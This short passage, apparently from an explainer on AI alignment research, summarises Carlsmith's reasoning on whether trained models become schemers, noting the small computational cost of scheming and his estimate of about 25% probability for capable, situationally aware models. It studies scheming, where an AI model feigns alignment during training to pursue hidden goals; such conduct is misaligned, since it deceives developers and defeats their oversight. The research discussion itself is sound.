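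A difference of 0.1% may also be too small to affect training. Carlsmith thinks other influences could easily outweigh it, such as how much room a model has to write out its reasoning or how early developers stop training. He believes the extra computation that scheming requires counts against it, but he still puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat above human level, understands its own situation, and was trained with standard methods on long, varied tasks.
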